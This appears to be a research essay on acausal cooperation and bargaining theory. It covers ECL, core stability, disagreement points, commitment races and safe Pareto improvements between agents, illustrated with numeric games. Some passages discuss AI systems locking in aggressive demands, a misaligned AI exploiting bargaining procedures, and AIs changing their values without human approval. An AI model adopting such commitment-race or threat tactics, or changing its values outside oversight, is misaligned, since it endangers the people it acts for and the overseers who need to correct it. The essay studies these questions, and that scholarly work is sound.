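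Agents in ECL have no shared device or shared past. Treutlein says their decisions depend on each other because they reason in similar ways, which one could call an abstract common cause. But a dependency equilibrium also requires all players to have the same beliefs about how their actions are linked. He considers this too much to assume unless something forces their beliefs to agree, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation. Acausal traders do simulate each other, so the assumption suits them better. In ECL, if DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, Bob would learn little about Alice from his own decision to leave, and he would do better to keep his resources.

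### Leaving as a group

Other beliefs might lead an agent to leave together with a few partners. The core is the set of feasible outcomes in which no group of agents, including a group of one or of everybody, could get more for all its members by acting on its own.

What a group can get by leaving depends on how everyone else responds. In the running game, a player 1 who leaves gets 3 if player 2 responds with a2 and −3 if player 2 responds with a3. The threat-based outcome (2.5, 4.75) is therefore in the core if outsiders do their worst, but not if they pursue their own values.

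With additive separability, a group's prospects are easy to calculate. Each member gets whatever the members produce for it, plus an assumed contribution from each outsider. Treutlein considers three assumptions about outsiders:

- They do as much harm to the group as they can. The resulting core is called the α-core. It is the largest of the three, because leaving is least attractive when the response is harshest.
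- They play the Nash equilibrium, each pursuing its own values.
- They may form groups of their own and choose anything that is Pareto optimal for the group they form. The group that left expects the least helpful of these choices from each outsider.

### Two players who do better without the third

In one of Treutlein's examples, three players each have three options. Each cell shows what the option contributes to players 1, 2 and 3, and a player's utility is the sum of what it receives.

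| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If each player pursues only its own interest, all choose option 1 and get 3. These payoffs are also the threat point, since option 1 is best for the player who chooses it and gives the others nothing. With (3, 3, 3) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution has players 1 and 2 put a third of their effort into option 2 and two thirds into option 3, while player 3 stays with option 1. The payoffs are then (4.33, 4.33, 5.67).

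But players 1 and 2 can get 5 each by both choosing option 2, whatever player 3 does. The Nash solution gives the largest gain to the player who contributes least, because it takes no account of contributions. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (4.5, 4.5, 5), so players 1 and 2 would leave that agreement too.

The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core, but player 3 gains nothing from it and gets exactly 3 in every core outcome of this game. If the other two switch entirely from option 2 to option 3, each loses 1, and player 3 can give back at most 0.5. So no agreement can benefit all three players and also be stable against groups leaving.

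Agents without contact can't arrange to leave together, but player 1 may take its own departure as evidence that player 2 will leave too. Suppose player 1 switches to option 2, and player 2 either does the same, with probability *p*, or goes back to option 1. Player 1 then expects 2.5 + 2.5*p*. If *p* is above about 73%, this is more than the 4.33 it gets from the Nash solution, so player 1 has a reason to leave on its own. The Nash solution is still a dependency equilibrium, because the theorem requires only one set of beliefs that supports it. The theorem uses beliefs in which player 2 always goes back to option 1.

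### A game with no stable outcome

In Treutlein's other example, players 1 and 2 each have private goals and share a common goal. Player 3 happens to benefit when players 1 and 2 pursue their private goals.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 2 | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| Player 3 | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

At the Nash equilibrium, everyone chooses option 1 and the payoffs are (5, 5, 15). With those payoffs as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution has players 1 and 2 choose option 3, which gives (6, 6, 17). Everyone gains, but players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by leaving the agreement and choosing option 2, which leaves player 3 with 5.

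If outsiders respond with their Nash equilibrium actions, player 3 expects to get 15 alone and won't accept less. To give it 15, players 1 and 2 must contribute 10 units between them, which leaves them at most 6.33 each in an even split. They would rather leave together and get 8 each. Treutlein considers only the even split, but players 1 and 2 can also both do better by leaving if the split is uneven. Every feasible outcome therefore gives some group a reason to leave, so the core is empty.

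Treutlein calls this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Player 3's claim to 15 looks doubtful because it assumes that if player 3 left, players 1 and 2 would go on pursuing their private goals, although they would do better to cooperate with each other. But player 3 loses from any cooperation between the other two. Player 3 would get 15 if nobody in the universe had ever thought of acausal cooperation, and 5 if only players 1 and 2 had.

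### Outsiders who cooperate but don't threaten

Treutlein's third assumption is that when a group leaves the agreement, the remaining agents can form groups of their own but can't choose actions that merely hurt the group that left. He proves that under this assumption, the core is never empty as long as utilities are additively separable.

The three-player case shows how the proof works. Suppose each of the three possible pairs could secure the payoffs *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ for its members. We want to show that all three players together can reach these payoffs. Let each player split its effort equally between the actions it would take in its two pairs.

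Player 1 then gets half of what its pair with player 2 would produce for it, and half of what its pair with player 3 would. Each pair may have needed some help from the outsider for player 1 to reach *x*₁. But player 1 also gets half of what players 2 and 3 produce for it when they pair up without it. That is at least half of the help player 1 was counting on, because it had assumed the least helpful choice. Player 1 therefore gets at least *x*₁, and the same argument applies to the others.

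The argument extends to larger collections of groups if the shares of each player's effort add up to one. Herbert Scarf showed in 1967 that any game with this property, called balancedness, has a nonempty core. *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary when utility isn't transferable, so an unbalanced game may still have stable outcomes.

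The proof fails if outsiders are assumed to play the Nash equilibrium, because they might give less help than that assumption implies. In the game above, player 3 counts on 10 units from players 1 and 2, but gets nothing from them when they form a pair.

### Does the alternative disagreement point work?

The theorem led Treutlein to his alternative disagreement point. With additive separability, its formula is

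*d*ⱼ = max *u*ⱼⱼ + Σ *A*ᵢⱼ,

where *u*ⱼⱼ is what player *j* produces for itself, *A*ᵢⱼ is the least that player *i* might contribute to player *j* under the third assumption, and the sum runs over all the other players.

In the second game, each player can produce 5 for itself but can't count on anything from the others. Player 3 can no longer count on the 10 units from players 1 and 2, since they might form a pair. The disagreement point is therefore (5, 5, 5). From this point, the Nash solution has players 1 and 2 divide their effort equally between options 2 and 3, which gives (7, 7, 11). Players 1 and 2 do better here than at (6, 6, 17), but they can still get 8 each by leaving.

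The proposal makes no difference in the first game. Nobody can count on help there, so the disagreement point stays at (3, 3, 3), the Nash solution stays at (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), and players 1 and 2 still leave to get 5 each.

As stated, the proposal doesn't make the Nash solution stable against groups leaving. The formula for *d* covers only what each player could secure alone, so it ensures only that no single agent wants to leave. The theorem proves that stable outcomes exist, but not that the Nash solution is one of them.

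Treutlein also observes, correctly, that if *d* is in the core, the Nash solution is too, because any group that could improve on the solution could also improve on *d*. But an outcome is in the core only if no group, including the group of all players, can improve on it. So if *d* is in the core, no agreement can make everyone better off than *d*. The players then have nothing left to bargain over, and choosing *d* is the same problem as choosing the agreement.

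Another possible repair is to maximise the Nash product over stable outcomes only. In the second game, measured from (5, 5, 5) and under the third assumption, this has two solutions, roughly (8.40, 6.42, 6.98) and (6.42, 8.40, 6.98). Players 1 and 2 are in identical positions, but each solution gives one of them more than the other. The even outcome, (8, 8, 5), is also stable, but player 3 gains nothing from it, so its Nash product is zero. Agents who can't communicate would not know which solution the others had chosen.

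Treutlein leaves open how to choose a stable solution and suggests that the ROSE value may help. His report doesn't cover the ROSE value. He explains in his *report on modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* announcement that he did most of the work in 2018, four years before the ROSE value appeared.

### Which group should an agent join?

If the agreement among everyone is unstable, agents have to work out which smaller group to cooperate with. Checking every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since 20 value systems can form more than a million groups. Lukas Gloor discussed this choice informally in a 2018 Center on Long-Term Risk post on ECL, and he describes the post as half-baked and highly speculative.

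Gloor expects cooperators to form clusters around shared priorities. For example, one project might benefit four value systems, and a different project might benefit four others. Some value systems might belong to several clusters, and some agents might work outside their own cluster because they are unusually well placed to help someone else. He suggests that people cooperate mainly with value systems they already know, since knowing what others want makes it easier to help them. By the usual evidential reasoning, distant civilisations with values we can't imagine would then also concentrate on values familiar to them.

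Gloor argues that the gains from compromise come from shared priorities and from differences in what agents are good at, not from the number of participants. A larger compromise would influence the behaviour of more agents, but each new participant would also claim a share of everyone's attention. An agent should therefore include the value systems from which it expects large gains, and needn't search for obscure ones.

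He argues for smaller groups mainly because working out what others want takes computing power. With unlimited computing power, he thinks, a compromise that included everyone would give the highest gains from trade. Treutlein's first game shows that including everyone needn't be best for each participant. Players 1 and 2 know exactly what player 3 wants and how to provide it, but they still do better without player 3.

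Small groups can also be bad for those left out. Gloor worries that agents will favour popular projects and neglect value systems that are rare or hard to help, so he recommends that they sometimes choose at random which unfamiliar values to explore. He also wants cooperators to avoid projects that would harm other participants. That would protect player 3 in the second game only if players 1 and 2 counted it as a participant, which they have a reason not to do.

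### When values don't add up

Treutlein's proof adds up separate contributions from each agent, so it doesn't cover agents whose values aren't additively separable, a case he leaves open. An older theorem by Scarf, which *On the core of normal form games with a continuum of players* (2019) restates, covers some of them. It guarantees a nonempty α-core if every agent chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set of actions and has a continuous and quasi-concave utility function. Quasi-concave means that a mixture of two joint plans is never worse for an agent than the worse of the two. *On Existence of alpha-Core Solutions for Games with Finite or Infinite Players* (2022) derives the same result from a theorem about more general preferences.

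An agent who cares about average happiness across all regions can meet this condition. If total happiness and total population both vary in proportion to what each region spends, a mixture of two plans gives an average between those of the two plans. An agent can also meet the condition if each additional unit of a good matters less to them as the total amount grows.

The two civilisations that want at least one copy of an archive don't meet the theorem's condition. The first gets 2 if it makes the copy and 3 if the other does. If each independently makes a copy with probability 1/2, the first gets 1.75 on average, because there is a one in four chance that no copy exists. This small game still has stable outcomes, since neither civilisation can secure more than 2 alone. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a stable outcome when many agents have values of this kind.

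Even where it applies, the older theorem assumes that outsiders respond to a departure by doing as much harm as they can. A group may stay in the agreement only because it fears this response, in which case agents who refuse to give in to threats would leave.

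## What happens when agents follow different solutions?

Even a stable agreement is of little use if each agent has worked out a different one. Suppose Alice follows the Nash solution, while Bob maximises the unweighted sum of their two utilities. Alice keeps 8.15 of her 10 units and spends 1.85 on Bob's aims. Bob keeps half a unit and gives her the other 4.5. She ends up with 12.65 and he with about 2.92, less than the 3.16 he would have had if neither had tried to cooperate.

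### The cost of a mismatch

An agent that gives Bob's utility a weight of *w* spends *w*²/2 units on his aims. If Alice uses the weight *w*₁ and Bob uses *w*₂, then

Alice gets 15 − (*w*₁² + *w*₂²)/2

Bob gets *w*₁ + *w*₂.

Here *w*₁ is 1.92 and *w*₂ is 1. Some of Bob's loss is waste, because 1.85 of the units spent on his aims are in Alice's region and only 0.5 are in his own. If they had divided the same 2.35 units evenly between the regions, Bob would have had 3.06 and Alice would still have had 12.65. That is still less than 3.16 for Bob, so waste explains only part of his loss. The rest comes from his giving Alice 4.5 units instead of the 3.15 he would have given under the Nash solution.

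The result is the same if they swap rules, since the formulas are symmetric in the two weights. Bob then follows the Nash solution exactly and still gets 2.92. So an agent can lose by cooperating even if its own rule is a good one.

Small differences matter much less, because the waste grows roughly with the square of the gap between the weights. Suppose Alice uses the Nash weight of 1.92 and Bob uses the ROSE weight of 2.11. She gets 10.93 and he gets 4.03, so both do better than they would alone, and the waste reduces Bob's payoff by less than a hundredth of a unit.

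Disagreement about *d* can cause larger losses. Suppose Bob can again lower Alice's utility by 10 with each unit he spends, and that he measures the Nash solution from the threat point while Alice measures it from the equilibrium. Bob expects both of them to spend everything on his aims, so Alice gives him 1.85 units and gets nothing back. She ends up with 8.15, below the 10 she would have had alone, and he gets 5.08. Bob has only used a disagreement point that favours him, and hasn't harmed or threatened Alice.

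In the running game, the effect of a mismatch depends on which equilibrium each player aims for. Two of the game's ROSE equilibria are (4.5, 3) and (3, 4.5). If each player aims for the one that favours itself, player 1 tosses a coin between its two rows, player 2 tosses a coin between a1 and a2, and each has an expected payoff of 3.5. If each aims for the one that favours the other, they play b1 and a1 and get 4 each.

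### Does correlation bring the agents together?

Treutlein hopes that an agent who looks for and finds a simple rule has evidence that similar agents will find the same one. But two agents who are sure that their decisions are linked may still have different beliefs about how they are linked.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will aim for whatever outcome player 1 aims for, and player 2 believes the same about player 1. Player 1 should then aim for (4.5, 3) and player 2 for (3, 4.5), so each expects 4.5 but gets 3.5. If each instead believes that the other will be exactly as generous as it is, both should be generous, and they reach (4, 4). Agents who think alike could share either belief, and the payoff table doesn't show which is correct.

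Experience may not correct such beliefs either. Suppose Alice doesn't follow the Nash solution because she thinks Bob would pursue only his own values even if she did. If she had followed it, Bob would have too, but she never finds out because she didn't make that choice. Agents can be excellent at predicting what a program will do and still disagree about what it would have done if another program had behaved differently. In ECL, agents also don't observe the results of the choices they do make.

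On this view, a correlation depends partly on how each agent thinks about the other, and two agents can disagree about it without either making a mistake that evidence would reveal. Exact copies could hardly disagree in this way. The methods that best predict actual programs may also lead to the same answers about hypothetical choices, in which case highly capable agents might converge. But agents who want different things, and so have something to trade, may be far from exact copies.

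DiGiovanni gives further reasons for doubt in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Two agents can accept the same decision theory but differ in how they model a problem, which evidence they find important and what shortcuts they use. He also thinks bargaining differs from problems where we would expect capable agents to find the same best method, because how well a bargaining method works depends on whom you bargain with. An agent that has mostly dealt with others who give way will learn to ask for a lot, while one that has dealt with stubborn agents will learn to ask for less, and both may have learned the right lesson from their own history.

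### Commitment races

Agents may also choose incompatible demands deliberately. If you learn that the other side has irrevocably demanded most of the gains, your best response may be to accept what is left. So each side has a reason to fix its own demand before it learns the other's. Daniel Kokotajlo called this problem "commitment races" in 2019.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on bargaining between AI systems gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has done the same.

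To see why they would take this risk, suppose that both get nothing if both lock in a demand for 60%. If only one does, the other accepts 40%, and if neither does, they split the resource equally. An agent that thinks the other will lock in with probability *q* expects 60(1 − *q*) percent from locking in and 40*q* + 50(1 − *q*) percent from holding back. Locking in is better if *q* is below 1/5. Two agents who each put *q* at 10% will therefore both lock in and get nothing. Each choice is reasonable given the agent's beliefs, though both would prefer an equal split to this outcome.

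An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's has more reason to hold back. Suppose it thinks the other will lock in with probability 10% if it holds back. It then expects 49% of the resource from holding back. It expects less from locking in if it thinks the other would then lock in with probability above about 18%. A modest correlation between their choices is therefore enough to favor holding back, but the agent has to believe the correlation exists.

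Each AI could try to solve the problem with an escape clause, demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the other AI could exploit this clause by making a high demand of its own, so the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks an AI might prefer to leave the clause out.

Agents without contact don't observe each other's commitments, but they can still race by deciding which predictions to ignore. Under some decision theories, an agent should be updateless, which means following the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent rash commitments, such as insisting on one rule because the agent hadn't yet thought of a more impartial one. He doesn't think it prevents the races that worry him more. If two updateless agents both ignore predictions that would weaken their bargaining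 position, neither responds to the other's demand. They are effectively playing Chicken with simultaneous moves, and they crash if each is confident that the other will swerve.

### Bargaining over the rule

Agents who favour different rules could try to bargain over which one to use, but they would then need to know what happens if that bargain fails. Alice might say that each of them would go on following their own rule, which gives (12.65, 2.92). The Nash solution measured from that point gives about (12.76, 2.99), so Bob would still do better by not cooperating at all. He might reply that without an agreement on the rule they would each pursue their own values, which gives (10, 3.16), and so they would again disagree about *d*.

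DiGiovanni argues that bargaining problems are harder than prisoner's dilemmas in this respect. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation and need only a way to commit. Each can adopt a policy of cooperating only if the other has the same policy. Such a policy doesn't help two agents who want to commit to different outcomes.

A common answer is to demand a fair share and accept unfair offers rarely enough that the other side doesn't gain by making them. According to DiGiovanni, this solves the problem only if nearly everyone does the same, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. He sees no good reason to be confident of either. You avoid basing your policy on theirs so that they can't exploit you, and they may likewise avoid basing theirs on yours.

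Under Yudkowsky's proposal, agents with different ideas of fairness settle on an outcome where neither gains from its own idea. DiGiovanni agrees that this works once both agents have adopted the procedure, but objects that an agent may refuse to adopt it. He gives the example of an aligned AI called Friendly and a misaligned one called Clippy.

Suppose that Clippy plans to demand 80 out of 100 units and gets nothing if they fight. If it thinks Friendly will give in 90% of the time, it expects 72 units. Suppose also that the procedure would give each of them 30 if their demands clashed. Friendly would then have less to fear from a clash, and might give in only 40% of the time. With the procedure, Clippy would expect 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50, which is less than 72, so it opts out of the procedure.

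Friendly could promise not to bargain harder just because Clippy had joined. But to rely on this promise, Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved if Clippy had opted out, which DiGiovanni thinks may be harder than verifying other commitments. He does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since a wider range of agents will accept fair ones, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. He claims only that the usual arguments don't justify much confidence that they will.

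Both agents could also bind themselves to the result of a third computation before either knows the result. Neither can then discard a result it dislikes. But they have to choose the same computation, and an agent that can guess roughly what each computation will recommend has a reason to favour one over another.

### Making the clash less harmful

Agents who can't agree on a division might still agree to make their disagreement less destructive. Suppose two parties would otherwise go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as it would have in a war, without the fighting. This assumes that each side knows that the other accepts the same estimate of who would win, as Macé (2024) notes in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

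The lottery is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents deal with each other that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever they would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022. In their version, people have delegates who will play a game for them, but can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. The people can give the delegates a different game instead. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if its outcome is at least as good for everyone as the original game's would have been, however the delegates play, as long as their play satisfies certain assumptions. One assumption is that the delegates never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Another is that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

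*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Conceding is always worse for player 2 than swerving, so player 2 would never concede without an agreement. The players agree to play a substitute game and to turn its outcome into real actions and payments.

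| | Original game | Substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 dares in the substitute game, player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 transfers 3 units to player 2, so the payoffs are (5, 3). They reach (3, 5) and (4, 4) in the same way, with larger transfers. If both dare in the substitute game, they use a random device in the real game so that both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each player −2 on average.

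Every payoff in the substitute game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In the equilibrium where both randomise, for example, each dares one time in six in either game, but the average payoff rises from about 2.67 to about 3.83. A player who expects to get its way and a player who expects a crash can both accept the substitute, even though they disagree about what would have happened.

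In the substitute game, the outcome is still bad if both players dare. If the players made that outcome harmless, daring would become more attractive, and a player who had expected the other to swerve might end up worse off.

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a gap in the case for using such improvements. Even if a change is better than the default for everyone, a player might prefer some third strategy to both.

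### When would each side agree?

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements for themselves. Their agents have probabilistic beliefs about each other, and each submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it acts.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for the people they represent. There are three possible slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one. The payoffs are (3, 1) for the first slot, (1, 3) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. If each assistant insists on its own side's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both sides get nothing.

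A renegotiation program contains a default program, which makes the demands its owner would have made anyway. If the other program also renegotiates, the first program works out what the two defaults would do. If the defaults would clash, it proposes a better outcome, such as the third slot. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. The programs can therefore make the same demands as before and still avoid the worst result.

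But the two programs might propose different improvements. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the clash. This set can depend on the other player's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Agreeing on that rule is a coordination problem, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that it isn't another bargaining problem, because players can adjust their sets to get the same result under any such rule.

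They prove that under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the scheduling game this is 1 for each side, the same as it would get by giving in completely. In the proof, each player adds outcomes to its set. These never raise the other player's payoff above that lowest efficient level, unless it was already higher, so the other player has little reason to hold out for them.

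Some of the assumptions concern the players' beliefs. Each player must be certain that the other won't treat it worse for using a program that can renegotiate, and that if it adds the extra outcomes to its set, the other won't respond by removing any from its own. Clippy and Friendly show how the first belief could be wrong. A player that expects to do equally well with either program must prefer the one that accepts more outcomes. The model also assumes that the players can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs and submit their programs at the same time.

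### What this leaves undecided

In the running game, the lowest efficient payoff is 2 for each player, so the guarantee doesn't help players who would otherwise get (3, 3). If player 2 threatened a3, player 1 refused and player 2 carried out the threat, the guarantee would help, because renegotiation would raise player 1's payoff from −3 to at least 2 without lowering player 2's. But player 1 would then lose at most 0.5 by refusing, since yielding gives it only 2.5. If player 2 foresaw this, it might decline to renegotiate, as Clippy does.

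The guarantee is even weaker for Alice and Bob. In some efficient outcomes they spend everything on Alice's aims, and in others they spend everything on Bob's, so each one's lowest efficient payoff is 0. They could use a renegotiation program to remove the waste from their mismatch. This would raise Bob's payoff from 2.92 to 3.06, but he would still be worse off than without cooperation. Safe Pareto improvements can limit the damage from incompatible demands, but they don't determine which demands are fair.

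DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players generally can't be guaranteed more than this. Whenever players prefer different outcomes, they can hold beliefs under which they do no better than the guarantee, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

Choosing among several improvements is a bargaining problem, with the original game as the disagreement point. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study it in random two-player games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Allowing payments makes improvements available in many more games but tends to make choosing among them harder, since one player can gain at the other's expense. They measure this difficulty partly by the share of its best possible gain that each player gets under the Nash solution. The question of which bargaining solution to use therefore comes up again, but with less at stake, because nobody does worse than in the original game.

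The Center on Long-Term Risk is now studying what would make agents willing to take part in an improvement that softens conflict. An agent that expects such an improvement might raise its demands, much as insured people may take more risks. Its partner would then have a reason not to take part. The Center is considering two possible safeguards. One is that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its partner takes part. The other, which may be harder to arrange, is that they also stay the same whatever the agent expects its partner to do.

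Timing may matter too, especially for surrogate goals, another kind of safe Pareto improvement. An agent with a surrogate goal responds to threats against some substitute as it would to threats against what it really cares about. A threatener then has a reason to target the substitute if that is easier, and any threat it carries out does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so it wants to find out which early decisions by AI developers could rule them out. For example, a strict ban on an AI changing its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal after a war that left nobody to approve the change. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though not with overwhelming probability, and reports that current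 models mostly reason poorly about them.

### Can it work without contact?

The substitute game in Chicken requires a joint, binding agreement and a way to make payments. Renegotiation programs need neither, but they must be able to read each other. In acausal trade, detailed prediction could replace reading. If each agent can predict the other's whole policy, including what it would do by default, both can work out where their demands clash and which improvements both would accept. They would have to predict accurately, recognise a willingness to renegotiate even when it takes an unfamiliar form, and use the same rule to choose among those improvements.

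In ECL, agents know only in general terms how others like them think, so they can't check what any particular agent has committed to. They also have no fight that they could replace with a lottery. When additively separable agents follow different rules, the harm comes from what each gives and what each fails to receive. If Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to use a weight of 1 or 1.92, she could hedge by using about 1.46, which would reduce the expected waste. But if Bob's weight turned out to be 1, he would get only 2.46, even less than if she had followed the Nash solution.
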